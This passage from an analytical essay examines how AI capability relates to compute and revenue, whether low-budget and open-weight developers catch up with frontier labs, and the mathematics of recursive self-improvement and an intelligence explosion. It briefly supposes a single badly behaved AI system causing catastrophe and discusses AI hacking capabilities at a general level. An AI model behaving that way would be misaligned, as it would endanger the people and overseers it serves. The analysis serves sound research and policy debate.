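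Altman supports the second observation with a price comparison but gives no figures for the third. He also writes about value to society, while a developer can only spend what it collects or borrows. The two can differ widely. In his comparison, the price per token fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024, so customers would have had to buy about 150 times as many tokens for revenue to stay the same.

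### OpenAI's compute and revenue

In September 2025, Altman (2025) called more compute "the literal key to increasing revenue". The following January, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, published figures for this claim in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026). She measures compute in gigawatts of electrical power and revenue as annual recurring revenue. The last column below divides one by the other.

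| Year | Compute | Revenue | Revenue per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | $2 billion | $10 billion |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | $6 billion | $10 billion |
| 2025 | About 1.9 GW | Over $20 billion | About $10.5 billion |

Compute grew 9.5-fold over the two years and revenue about tenfold, which gives an exponent of 1.02. Friar writes that revenue "directly tracks available compute" and that more compute would have brought faster growth. She describes a cycle in which compute leads to better models, better models attract more customers, and those customers' payments fund more compute.

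A reader raised these figures in Tremlett and Ord's forum discussion, taking OpenAI to mean that both costs and value rise exponentially. Ord found the match suspiciously close. His measure of accuracy rises so slowly with compute that revenue would have to grow as the 20th power of accuracy, and that relation would have had to hold through the shift from pretraining to reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. He argued that an exponent of one might be natural in physics, but revenue also depends on competitors, on how useful people find extra intelligence, and on whether a company is running out of new customers. He also noted that OpenAI had not made clear which compute it was counting.

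Ord thought it more likely that revenue was paying for compute. If a company spends on compute in proportion to its revenue, and the price of a gigawatt stays the same, compute and revenue will grow at the same rate whatever effect compute has on sales. Friar's account supports this reading, since revenue funds compute in the cycle she describes, and she adds that OpenAI commits capital in stages "against real demand signals". Ord also suggested that OpenAI might be setting its prices so that revenue kept pace with investment. He did not believe that ten times the compute in one of those years would have brought ten times the revenue.

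Compute could also raise revenue without making models more intelligent. Running a model for twice as many paying customers takes roughly twice the compute and brings in twice the money. If OpenAI turned customers away for lack of capacity, Friar is right that more compute would have raised revenue. But that revenue would have come from serving more people with the same model, whereas Altman's third observation is about making models more intelligent.

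Even if the exponent is truly one, the spending could still lose money. With constant returns, a company that loses money on one gigawatt loses ten times as much on ten. Investors also need to know whether a gigawatt costs more or less each year than the roughly $10 billion it brings in.

### Revenue per point on Epoch's index

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, related revenue to capability more directly. It wanted to predict when an AI system would be so good at coding that a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI tools. One of its three methods extrapolates the leading AI developer's revenue as an exponential function of the Epoch Capabilities Index. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the index.

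Revenue has grown tenfold per 15 points, slightly faster than the time horizon, which grows eightfold at the earlier rate of about five points per doubling. To get an exponent for compute, we also need to know how much compute 15 points require. The AI Futures Project assumes that the index rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, currently by 15 points a year, so tenfold revenue per 15 points is the same as tenfold per year.

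If compute grows by a factor of *a* each year and revenue by a factor of *b*, revenue is automatically a power of compute, with exponent log *b* / log *a*. The next table uses the growth rates that Ord cited in January 2025 for raw training compute and effective compute.

| Revenue growth per year | Measure of compute | Compute growth per year | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 times (OpenAI, 2023 to 2025) | Gigawatts | 3.1 times | 1.02 |
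| 3.2 times (OpenAI, 2023 to 2025) | Effective compute | 12 times | 0.46 |
| 10 times (AI Futures Project) | Raw training compute | 4 times | 1.66 |
| 10 times (AI Futures Project) | Effective compute | 12 times | 0.93 |

The same revenue growth can imply increasing or diminishing returns, depending on how we count compute. For someone deciding whether to buy more chips, effective compute is the better measure, because new chips don't come with better algorithms. If we use the raw-compute exponent of 1.66, we attribute gains from algorithms to chips. But nobody knows precisely how fast effective compute grows. Combining Ho and colleagues' confidence interval for algorithmic savings with fourfold growth in raw compute gives an exponent anywhere between 0.76 and 1.16.

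The main problem is that everything else about the business was growing too, and a more precise growth rate would not solve it. Suppose the true exponent is 0.6, so that twelve times the effective compute brings 4.4 times the revenue. If new customers and new products multiply revenue by another 2.25 each year, revenue still grows tenfold a year. The record would look the same with an exponent of 0.93 and no growth from other causes. More years of data wouldn't help distinguish the two cases if all the growth rates stayed steady.

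The AI Futures Project acknowledges much of this. Its fit leaves out profit margins and the share of compute that serves customers, and it notes that revenue might not be exponential in the index even if both stayed fixed. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but the group expected growth to slow and assumed a current rate of five- to sevenfold a year. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, that implies revenue is proportional to effective compute raised to a power between 0.65 and 0.78.

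Revenue growth per index point varies between companies. OpenAI's revenue grew from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025. At Epoch AI's estimate of 14 index points a year, that is roughly a 3.5-fold increase per 15 points, far less than tenfold. Market share, prices and the choice of customers are likelier causes of such a large gap between two leading developers than the intelligence of their models.

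A developer could get better evidence by offering a more capable model to a random half of its customers, at the same price per token, and comparing what the two halves spend. This would measure how capability affects spending, other things being equal, but it would miss customers who join or leave because of what competitors offer.

### From code to software that people use

The choice of outcome can change the result as much as the choice of capability scale. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 software developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same calendar week a year earlier, measuring the difference 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

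Earlier tools suggest code as the programmer types, while later agents write and edit code themselves, some without supervision. The table shows activity as a multiple of its level before adoption. A commit is a saved set of related changes, a pull request submits finished changes for review, and a release is a packaged version of the software.

| Measure | With autocomplete | With autocomplete and agents |
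|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 3.3 times | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 1.5 times | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 1.4 times | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 1.1 times | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.1 times | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.1 times | 1.3 times |

The gain is seventeenfold in lines of code but 30% in releases. Part of the gap comes from AI agents writing wordier code, but this can't explain why commits rose by 180% and releases by so much less.

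Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to bottlenecks. Each stage of software production combines the output of the stage before with human work, such as reviewing changes or deciding what to publish. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for missing human effort. In the standard formula for such a process, with their estimated weight of 0.75 on the earlier stage's output, a stage produces

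output = (0.75 × *x*⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3),

where *x* is the output of the previous stage and all quantities equal 1 before adoption. If lines of code rise 3.3-fold, the formula gives 1.5 times as many changed files, 1.3 times as many commits and, after three further stages, 1.09 times as many releases. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only about 9%. A developer could then have explosive returns on one scale and nearly none on another. Agents did better than this because they also help with later stages, for example by creating pull requests, so the bottleneck can move as models improve.

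The study also provides some evidence that capability itself matters. Among developers who adopted Anthropic's Claude Code within three weeks of its release, the effect on commits was stable while Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 were Anthropic's leading models, then rose sharply after Opus 4.5 was released. Tracking the same people across several models is more informative than comparing a company's revenue with its compute, but the developers may also have changed how they worked over those months.

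The gains largely disappear when measured by how much people use the products. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026, and the number of new Chrome extensions more than doubled from its 2023 level. Yet on the iPhone, Android and Chrome stores, the total number of ratings or downloads for each month's new products in their first three months was flat or falling. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

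The new apps may be worse, or good apps may go unnoticed because people have limited attention. Demirer and colleagues can't distinguish between these explanations. Their data also don't cover software that companies write for their own use, where extra code could be valuable without anyone downloading it. The developers chose when to adopt the tools, and may have done so because they were about to start a busy project. To check this, the researchers applied the same method to two tools without AI. One had no lasting effect on commits and the other raised them by 23%, compared with 109% for the agents that work alongside a programmer.

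Other measures of software also give mixed results. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) reports that yearly growth in new packages on PyPI, a public library of Python code, rose from 1% to 23% after coding agents arrived, but cautions that this does not show how much usable software has increased. *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026) estimates that AI writes 29% of Python functions in the United States but has raised quarterly code contributions by only 3.6%. Much of the AI-written code probably replaces code that programmers would have written themselves.

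Friar writes that customers who build on OpenAI's models spend in proportion to the outcomes they get, although customers who pay per token are paying for the text the model reads and writes. Given these results, if a software firm buys tokens in proportion to the code it produces, its bill rises much faster than its number of releases. The AI developer's revenue is then exponential on a scale where the customer's number of finished products is nearly flat. This can continue while customers expect the extra code to pay off later or value the time it saves, but not indefinitely if the code neither pays off nor saves time.

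### Money as the least bad scale

One response to these conflicting measures is to use money. Dollars have a true zero and equal units, and they put costs and benefits on the same scale. What customers will pay for an upgrade shows how much it is worth to them, even if nobody can say how much more intelligent the new model is. An investor only needs to know how money earned relates to money spent, and can do without a capability scale.

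But a model's revenue can differ from its value to customers, because its price depends on competition. Suppose a customer would get $100 worth of work a month from an older model and $150 worth from a new one, and each costs $20 a month to provide. A monopolist with the new model could charge up to $150. If a competitor offers the old model at cost, the customer can gain $80 by choosing it, so the new model can't sell for more than $70. If a competitor offers an equally good new model, the price falls towards $20.

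Subsidies distort the scale in the other direction, because investors can pay for growth that customers would not fund. SiliconANGLE (2026) cited a report in January that OpenAI's loss would more than double to $17 billion that year. In Business Chief's *Open AI CFO*, Friar describes the company's growth as "earned, not subsidised". Fortune (2025), citing The Information, reported that OpenAI had improved its "compute margin", the share of revenue left after the cost of running models for paying users. All three claims can be true, because the margin leaves out research, training and free users. A company can therefore earn more on each paying customer while its total loss grows.

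Revenue also depends on adoption. Friar's stated priority for 2026 was closing the gap between what AI can do and how people use it. Closing that gap would raise OpenAI's revenue even if its models didn't improve, and a chart of revenue against capability would then show a vertical line. Advertising, which OpenAI announced in January 2026, further weakens the link between capability and revenue because it earns money from people's attention as well as from the quality of the answers.

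In his essay for Forethought, Ord pointed out that increasing financial returns would explain why a few companies each invest as much as they can. But that pattern is weak evidence for an exponent above one, because training a leading model is a large fixed cost, and industries with large fixed costs tend to have few companies even when returns diminish.

Money is a good scale for investors if they count profit over the life of the investment instead of revenue in a single year. It works less well for judging what AI does for everyone else. If competition cut the price of a model by 90% and people used it five times as much, the developer's revenue would halve while its customers got more work done.

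## Whether developers with small budgets catch up

A developer that spends billions on a model can earn the money back only if rivals don't soon offer the same thing for less. Governments also care how long the developer's lead lasts, because that determines how many people will be able to use the most capable systems. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argued that the lead over "meek" models, those from developers with small budgets, will shrink. A year later, all three worked with Fogelson and other colleagues to show that this conclusion depends on how people measure capability.

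### A fixed budget against a growing one

The 2025 paper compares two developers that each start with a $1,000 training run, enough for about 10²⁰ operations. One keeps its budget fixed, while the other multiplies its spending by about 3.6 a year, the estimated rate at which investment in the largest models had grown. Each year, both benefit from chips that deliver 1.4 times as many operations per dollar and algorithms that get 2.8 times as much out of each operation. Effective compute therefore grows about 3.9-fold a year for the developer with the fixed budget and 14-fold for the other.

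Gundlach and colleagues convert compute into loss with a version of Hoffmann and colleagues' law, in which the reducible loss falls as compute to the power −0.155. Both developers start with a reducible loss of about 0.85 nats, so after *t* years

gap in loss = 0.85 × (3.9^(−0.155*t*) − 14^(−0.155*t*)).

The gap grows to about 0.20 nats in a little over three years, then shrinks to 0.09 after ten years and 0.01 after twenty. By then the richer developer has removed nearly all of its reducible loss, while the poorer one is still improving. The starting budget doesn't affect when the gap peaks, but the exponent does. With an exponent of 0.057, which the paper takes from the older scaling law, the gap keeps growing for nine or ten years.

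People who only want to run a model catch up faster than those who train their own. The paper assumes that the same money runs a model with nine times the effective parameters each year. If developers enlarge models and data in equal proportion, a model nine times larger needs 81 times the training compute. Frontier budgets don't grow that fast, so a user with a fixed budget can eventually afford to run the best model.

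### Evidence from benchmarks and prices

Gundlach and colleagues also use an S-shaped curve to convert loss into scores on MMLU, the test of academic knowledge on which Chinchilla beat Gopher, since few people care about loss for its own sake. They find the same pattern, in which the gap starts small, grows, and then shrinks again. If a task requires five correct answers in a row, the frontier developer keeps its advantage for longer. The size of that advantage is less certain because no model in their data scored above 80%, so the fitted curve limits the chance of getting all five right to 33%.

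They also ask how much text an ideal observer would need to tell which model predicts better. This observer sees the probability each model gives to every token. With a 5% risk of error, the number of tokens needed is about 2.65 divided by the gap in loss, which gives 13 tokens at the peak of the gap and about 220 after twenty years. The increase supports their case, but 220 tokens is only a long paragraph, so such an observer could still easily tell the models apart.

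The researchers used real prices and a public leaderboard to compare the best model overall with the best one costing between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens. The gap on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, was largest in 2023 and 2024 and then shrank quickly. When they used parameter counts as a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap seemed to stay constant or grow, but they called the data inconclusive.

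Benchmark gaps also tend to close because scores can't exceed 100%, so no amount of spending can keep a developer far ahead once others score close to that limit. RedMonk (2026) describes how both open and closed models effectively solved GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. By late 2024, DeepSeek's open model matched Claude Sonnet's score of about 96%.

### Which gaps have to close

Fogelson and colleagues generalized this observation. They consider any measure of performance that never falls as compute increases. One developer's effective compute grows by a factor *a* each year and another's by a larger factor *b*, both above one. They call the measure "meek" if the gap between the two developers always shrinks towards zero in the long run, and "mighty" if it doesn't.

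A measure with an upper limit is always meek, because both developers' scores keep rising toward the same highest value. The proof requires only that the poorer developer's effective compute grows without end.

If the measure has no upper limit, the gap closes only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute:

performance / log log *C* → 0 as *C* grows.

Taking the logarithm of each developer's compute shows why this is the dividing line. After *t* years, the logarithms are roughly *t* log *a* and *t* log *b*. Their difference keeps growing, but their ratio settles at log *b* / log *a*. A second logarithm turns this fixed ratio into a fixed difference, so the developers stay a constant distance apart on a measure equal to log log *C*. The gap closes on any measure that grows more slowly.

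Log log *C* grows extremely slowly. To raise it by equal steps, a developer has to square its compute each time, going from 10³ to 10⁶, 10¹² and 10²⁴ operations. None of the paper's measures that rise without limit grows this slowly, so in practice the main question is whether a measure has a ceiling.

The result for measures without a ceiling also assumes that gains per unit of log log *C* eventually only rise or only fall. Without this assumption, a measure could grow very slowly on average but in large, increasingly rare jumps. Each jump would open a wide gap between developers until the poorer one reached it too.

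In an example with round numbers, a frontier developer and a developer with a small budget both get four times as much effective compute per dollar each year. Only the frontier developer also triples its spending each year, so its effective compute grows twelvefold. Both start with a reducible loss of 1 and can complete tasks one hour long. Reducible loss falls in proportion to effective compute to the power −0.15, and task length doubles whenever that loss halves, as in the earlier example of independent steps.

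| Years | Reducible loss, fixed budget | Reducible loss, frontier | Gap in loss | Gap in log₁₀ compute | Task length, fixed budget | Task length, frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.354 | 0.155 | 0.20 | 2.4 | 2.8 hours | 6.4 hours |
| 10 | 0.125 | 0.024 | 0.10 | 4.8 | 8 hours | 42 hours |
| 20 | 0.0156 | 0.0006 | 0.015 | 9.5 | 64 hours | 1,728 hours |

After twenty years the gap in loss has almost disappeared, although the frontier developer uses about 3.5 billion times as much compute. The gap in log compute has grown steadily, and the gap in task length has grown faster and faster.

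### Nines of reliability

Fogelson and colleagues pair several measures that have a limit with close relatives that have none:

| Measure with a limit | Related measure without one |
|---|---|
| Error rate | Nines of reliability |
| Share of games won against a fixed opponent | Bradley-Terry strength |
| Success rate on tasks of a fixed length | Time horizon |
| Share of tests on which a model misbehaves | Expected harm from misbehaviour |

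Engineers describe a system that works 99.9% of the time as having three nines of reliability. The number of nines is log₁₀(1/error rate), so each extra nine means a tenfold drop in errors. If errors in the example fall in proportion to the reducible loss, each extra nine takes about 4.6 million times as much compute. The frontier developer then gains a nine roughly every six years, and the developer with the fixed budget gains one roughly every eleven.

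Suppose both models start with an error rate of 10%. After twenty years, the cheaper model fails once in 640 tasks and the frontier model once in 17,280. The difference is 0.15 percentage points, and someone who uses a model a few times a week would hardly notice it. A company that runs a million tasks a year would have about 1,560 failures with the cheaper model and 58 with the frontier model. Avoiding the extra failures could be worth a lot of money if each one is expensive.

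The last pair in the table depends on how much damage each failure does. If misbehaviour becomes 20% rarer every year, but each failure does 50% more harm than the year before because systems are more capable, expected harm rises by 20% a year even though the test score improves.

Fogelson and colleagues illustrate the choice with two software engineers who use AI to write code. One has to check the code after, say, every few hours' worth of human work and wants it to be right as often as possible. The other wants the longest task the AI can finish with a tolerable risk of error. The researchers model both cases with METR's data, using its older doubling time of seven months and assuming the two developers are level when GPT-4 comes out in March 2023. The growth rates are close to those in the example above and imply the following figures.

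| Years after GPT-4 | 50% time horizon, fixed budget | 50% time horizon, frontier | Success on one-hour tasks, fixed budget | Success on one-hour tasks, frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22 minutes | 64 minutes | 29% | 51% |
| 5 | 2.6 hours | 37 hours | 69% | 96% |
| 10 | 67 hours | 14,300 hours | 97% | 99.97% |

An engineer who checks the work every hour would pay extra for the frontier model in the early years but would have little reason to after ten years. By then, an engineer who wants to hand over ever longer projects would find the frontier model about 200 times better. The researchers call their curves stylised estimates, and the horizons in the last row are far longer than METR can measure.

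A tiny lead can also win the whole reward when only rank counts. If a government gives a contract to whichever model scores highest, the frontier developer wins it even when the gap in scores has almost closed. Fogelson and colleagues leave such contests out of their classification because the reward depends on several developers' capabilities.

### Opposite policies

Export controls on advanced chips are meant to keep a rival's AI less capable. If the capability has no ceiling, a country that restricts a rival's compute can stay ahead for as long as the controls work. If it has a ceiling, the controls only delay the rival, which eventually reaches the ceiling through better algorithms and cheaper hardware.

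Investors also need to know whether developers with small budgets will catch up. On a measure without a ceiling, heavy spending gives a company a lasting advantage, and regulators should worry that a few firms will dictate who may use the best systems and on what terms. On a measure with a ceiling, the advantage is temporary and regulators have to deal with many developers. Fogelson and colleagues say that regulating so many might require enforcement through the hardware itself, which would take new technology and a lot of political will.

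Gundlach and colleagues call the years when frontier developers are far ahead a "governance window". During that time, regulators can concentrate on a few companies, and trusted organisations can develop safety procedures before everyone has similar models. The researchers doubt that limits on total compute will be enough afterwards. The rules they discuss focus on models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations in the European Union and 10²⁶ in the United States, but better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations.

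A single field can call for both approaches. Helping an attacker reproduce a known software flaw is a threshold capability. Once a model can do it reliably, further improvement adds little harm, and cheaper models will eventually manage it too. By contrast, the number of targets an attacker can hit at once has no obvious ceiling, and success against a well-defended network depends on how good the defender's AI is. Chip controls could therefore fail to stop the spread of simple attacks but still preserve a lead in sophisticated ones.

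The effect of wide access on safety is also disputed. More developers at the frontier means more danger if one badly behaved system is enough to cause a catastrophe, but wide access may offer some protection if many well-behaved systems can defend against the few bad ones.

### The lag of open-weight models

Much of the real-world evidence concerns open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Researchers usually report how many months these models lag behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI found an average lag of three months, or about 7 points on its capabilities index, between January 2023 and October 2025. For January to May 2026, it reported a lag of four months, or 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11 points.

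The four-month figure uses a generous definition of catching up. Epoch AI repeatedly resamples the benchmark results and counts an open model as level with an earlier closed one if it scores higher in at least 5% of the samples. If the open model's actual score has to be higher, the lag is six months. That fits the 8-point gap better, since the index rises by 14 or 15 points a year and so takes six or seven months to rise 8 points. The true lag may be longer, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and closed developers don't always release their best models.

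The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, that open models lagged by six to ten months in hacking skills through most of 2025, and by four to seven months after that. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, a June 2026 model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the simulated attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its research on the subject, gives a lag of six to seven months for hacking skills in October 2026.

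A lag measured in months depends only on the order of the models and their release dates, so changing the spacing between scores on the index doesn't affect it. People who defend computer networks can also use the lag to estimate how long they have to prepare before attackers can download a similar model.

But it is hard to tell from the lag alone how much more capable the best model is. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. GLM-5.2 could still be only a few months behind, because closed models had improved very quickly. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) reports a similar gap in general ability. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index 3.4 months after a closed model had reached that level, but by then the best closed model had reached 60.

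When the frontier jumps ahead, the lag doesn't change immediately, but it grows afterwards if open models fail to follow. AISI therefore warned that its result couldn't show whether open models would soon match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. These two closed models from April 2026 had brought some of the largest jumps in hacking skill AISI had seen. The Decoder reported that in a later joint test by AISI and CAISI, Moonshot AI's open model Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading American models.

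The gap in time horizon can also grow while the lag in months stays constant. If time horizons double every 129 days, a model four months behind the frontier always has about half the frontier's horizon. It is about half an hour short when the frontier is at one hour, and about six hours short when the frontier is at twelve.

The lag still depends on which tests researchers use. In June 2026, *Prediction* (Dborin, 2026) extended the trend on the Artificial Analysis index and found that the lag would reach zero around 3 December 2026. But the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed just under five months. On 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177. According to Interconnects, Epoch AI and CAISI both test models in simple standard set-ups, without the coding software that developers train their models to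 use.

For many customers, the distance to the frontier matters less than whether a model is good enough for the job. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. Open models can also be much cheaper. AISI estimated that, at list prices, a long simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with either of the two Claude models.

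### Why the lag doesn't test the theory

The measured lags are poor evidence for or against the meek-models argument because open-weight developers don't have fixed budgets. In the worked example, the fixed-budget developer needs a year to match the progress the frontier makes in less than seven months. It falls another five months behind every year, whichever capability scale is used, even while the gap in loss is closing. Neither Epoch AI's nor AISI's figures show the lag growing that fast.

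Epoch AI estimates that Meta's Llama 2-70B took 8.1 × 10²³ operations to train in 2023 and that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ in January 2026, about seven times as many. At the price that Gundlach and colleagues assume for their starting year, the Kimi K2.5 run would cost $58 million. Chips have become cheaper since then, but a run of that size still costs far more than $1,000.

Open-weight developers may also learn from the frontier in ways the theory doesn't include. Kimi K2.5 scored within two index points of GPT-5, which came out less than six months earlier and, by a speculative estimate, used eleven times the compute. At the rate of progress that Ho and colleagues measured, better algorithms would have reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two in that time. Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, could explain part of the difference,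 as could tuning for public benchmarks or an error in the estimate of GPT-5's compute.

Access to such shortcuts can change. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Tom's Hardware, November 2026) reported that tighter rules on renting chips and stronger defences against distillation might increase the lag of Chinese models from 3–6 months to about 9 months.

### Limits of the theory

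The theory assumes that better chips and algorithms reach everybody. Fogelson and colleagues acknowledge that leading companies may keep their discoveries secret, but point out that the gap on a measure with a ceiling still closes eventually if some progress keeps spreading. That can take a very long time. If the poorer developer in the worked example gained only 1.5-fold a year instead of fourfold, and the frontier developer still gained twelvefold, the gap in loss after twenty years would be 0.30 instead of 0.015. The proof is therefore of little use to a regulator planning for the next five years, especially since the gap usually grows before it shrinks.

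Frontier spending may not keep growing exponentially either, because developers have to fund it from revenue. The classification would be the same if compute grew only as a power of time, though gaps would take longer to close. If frontier spending grew much more slowly than that, some gaps that should last under the theory could also close.

The 2025 argument also depends on what models learn. Gundlach and colleagues attribute convergence to the fixed supply of patterns in human text, since larger models learn ever rarer patterns until few are left. They are unsure whether this holds when models learn from reinforcement learning or from data they generate themselves, because a richer developer might keep finding new skills to teach. Small differences in loss might also matter a great deal in competition, where an opponent looks for situations the other side handles badly.

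Both papers mainly compare how well models perform a given task. A developer with more chips can also run more copies of a model and do more tasks, even if its rivals have equally good models. Fogelson and colleagues leave the economic value of that advantage to future research.

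## Whether AI research can feed on itself

A developer with a small budget benefits from discoveries that human researchers make elsewhere. If AI systems do the research, each better system can help produce the next one sooner. In 1966, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine that far surpassed people in every intellectual activity could also design better machines than people can, and he expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. Many people in the AI industry now call this process recursive self-improvement.

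### Proportional gains in intelligence

*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) examines two leading arguments for such an explosion. In one, published in 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers assumes a "proportionality thesis", which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each system can design a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, intelligence grows exponentially over successive generations.

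Percentage gains are meaningful only on a scale with a true zero, and no accepted scale of intelligence has one. Suppose four generations of machines score 100, 110, 121 and 133 on some scale. Each scores about 10% higher than the one before, as the thesis requires. If the same machines are scored on the logarithm of that scale, each generation gains about the same number of points, so the percentage gain shrinks each time and the thesis fails.

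Whether the series stalls doesn't depend on the scale. If the gains were 10 points, then 5, then 2.5 and so on, no machine would reach 120. A different scale would assign another number to that level of capability, but the series still wouldn't reach it.

Chalmers cites the computing pioneer Alan Turing as evidence, arguing that a relatively small advantage in design ability over the average person let Turing design a computer, while the average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad objects that this single observation comes from the early days of computing, when many easy discoveries remained, so it can't show that large gains would continue. He also doubts that the difference was small, because Turing's results suggest he was a far better designer than his contemporaries. The gap looks small on something like an IQ scale but large if we measure people by what they design.

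Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) draws on evolution instead. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he calls the key issue the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning what a mind gains by using its abilities to improve itself. He points out that human brains are only about three times as large as chimpanzee brains, but only humans have science and cities. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), he adds that human brains work much better than other primate brains in an extremely broad range of environments, including the Moon, for which evolution never prepared them.

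This is a good reason to doubt that returns to brain size had run out at the level of apes. But science and cities also depend on knowledge that people accumulated over thousands of years, so larger brains don't fully explain them. The comparison also leaves out feedback, because early humans used their larger brains to hunt and make tools, not to design even larger brains.

### Exponential inputs and linear gains

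Thorstad argues that exponential growth in computing power has led at best to linear gains on almost any measure of performance. His main evidence is Thompson, Ge and Manso's survey of chess, Go and other tasks that depend on computing power. He concludes that if intelligence follows the same pattern, computing power must grow faster than exponentially for intelligence to grow exponentially.

For chess and Go, this evidence depends entirely on the output scale, because the same gains are exponential when measured in winning odds instead of Elo points. The weather results support Thorstad somewhat better.

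Thorstad invited his opponents to supply measures that show consistent exponential growth, and wrote that nobody had offered a plausible one. METR's time horizon, which appeared a year later, is a candidate. But it proves no more than the original evidence did, because taking its logarithm makes exponential growth linear, just as converting Elo ratings back into odds makes linear growth exponential.

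Thorstad partly recognises that the choice of scale is a problem. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. He writes that anyone who concludes from this that computers became 33 million times more intelligent should explain what kind of intelligence they mean, and why more of it would proportionally improve the ability to design AI. A measure of research labour would meet this demand, because it counts how much of the design work a system can do.

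He also argues that ideas get harder to find. Researchers make the easy discoveries first, so the same effort achieves less over time. His example is Moore's law, the doubling of transistor numbers every two years. Between 1971 and 2014, semiconductor research became 18 times less productive, and the doublings continued only because research spending increased hugely.

Those 43 years contain about 21 doublings, so each doubling took roughly 14% more research than the one before. If every doubling had also doubled the amount of research that chips could do, each would have taken 57% as long as the last. Progress would then have exploded despite an eighteenfold fall in research productivity. Chips did not multiply research like this, so their history can't be used as a direct forecast. But it shows why falling research productivity alone can't rule out an explosion, and Thorstad accepts that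 many defenders of the explosion hypothesis already include falling productivity in their models.

### The feedback equation

Such models measure software in units of research labour. Let *S* be the amount of research that AI systems can do per month on a fixed stock of chips, and let *R* be all the research done so far. Suppose that

*S* = *R*^*r*,

so that each doubling of cumulative research produces *r* doublings of *S*. If AI systems do all the research, *R* grows at the rate *S*:

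d*R*/d*t* = *R*^*r*.

Starting from *R* = 1, the solution is *R* = e^*t* when *r* is 1, and otherwise

*R* = (1 + (1 − *r*)*t*)^(1/(1 − *r*)).

One unit of time is how long the first system would need to repeat all earlier research if it never improved. When *r* is below 1, growth never stops but is slower than exponential. For example, *S* grows linearly when *r* = 0.5. When *r* is above 1, the expression in the outer brackets falls to zero at time 1/(*r* − 1), where *R* and *S* become infinite.

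Each doubling of *S* takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the previous one, but twice as much labour is available to do it. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the last. The table assumes the first doubling takes a year.

| *r* | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth | Time for infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months | Infinite |
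| 0.8 | 12 months | 14 months | 17 months | 20 months | Infinite |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | Infinite |
| 1.2 | 12 months | 10.7 months | 9.5 months | 8.5 months | 9.2 years |
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6.0 months | 4.2 months | 3.4 years |

In every row, ideas get harder to find. Even at *r* = 2, each doubling takes 1.41 times as much research as the one before, but the labour force grows faster than the difficulty.

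Taking the logarithm of *S* turns the exponential at *r* = 1 into a straight line, but at *r* = 2, log *S* becomes infinite on the same date as *S*. A score with a ceiling would stay finite but reach its ceiling on that date. Changing the scale can therefore make growth look less explosive without changing when *S* doubles.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 version of the argument needs a fixed unit for the same reason. In his formula, the speed of intelligence growth is the design effort divided by "recalcitrance", the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. At *r* = 2, a fourfold rise in *S* halves recalcitrance if intelligence is measured by *S*, but doubles it if intelligence is measured by log *S*. The date at which intelligence becomes infinite is the same on both scales. In Bostrom's example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and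 becomes infinite at 18 months.

Nothing physical becomes infinite, so the equation must fail before that date. Thorstad recalls a 1960 model of world population that fitted the past well but predicted an infinite population by 2026. He also distinguishes absolute growth, measured in units, from relative growth, measured in per cent. Exponential growth accelerates only in absolute terms, and he doesn't think it is always fast enough for an explosion. For example, a quantity that doubles every two years takes twenty years to grow a thousandfold.

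### Estimating the exponent

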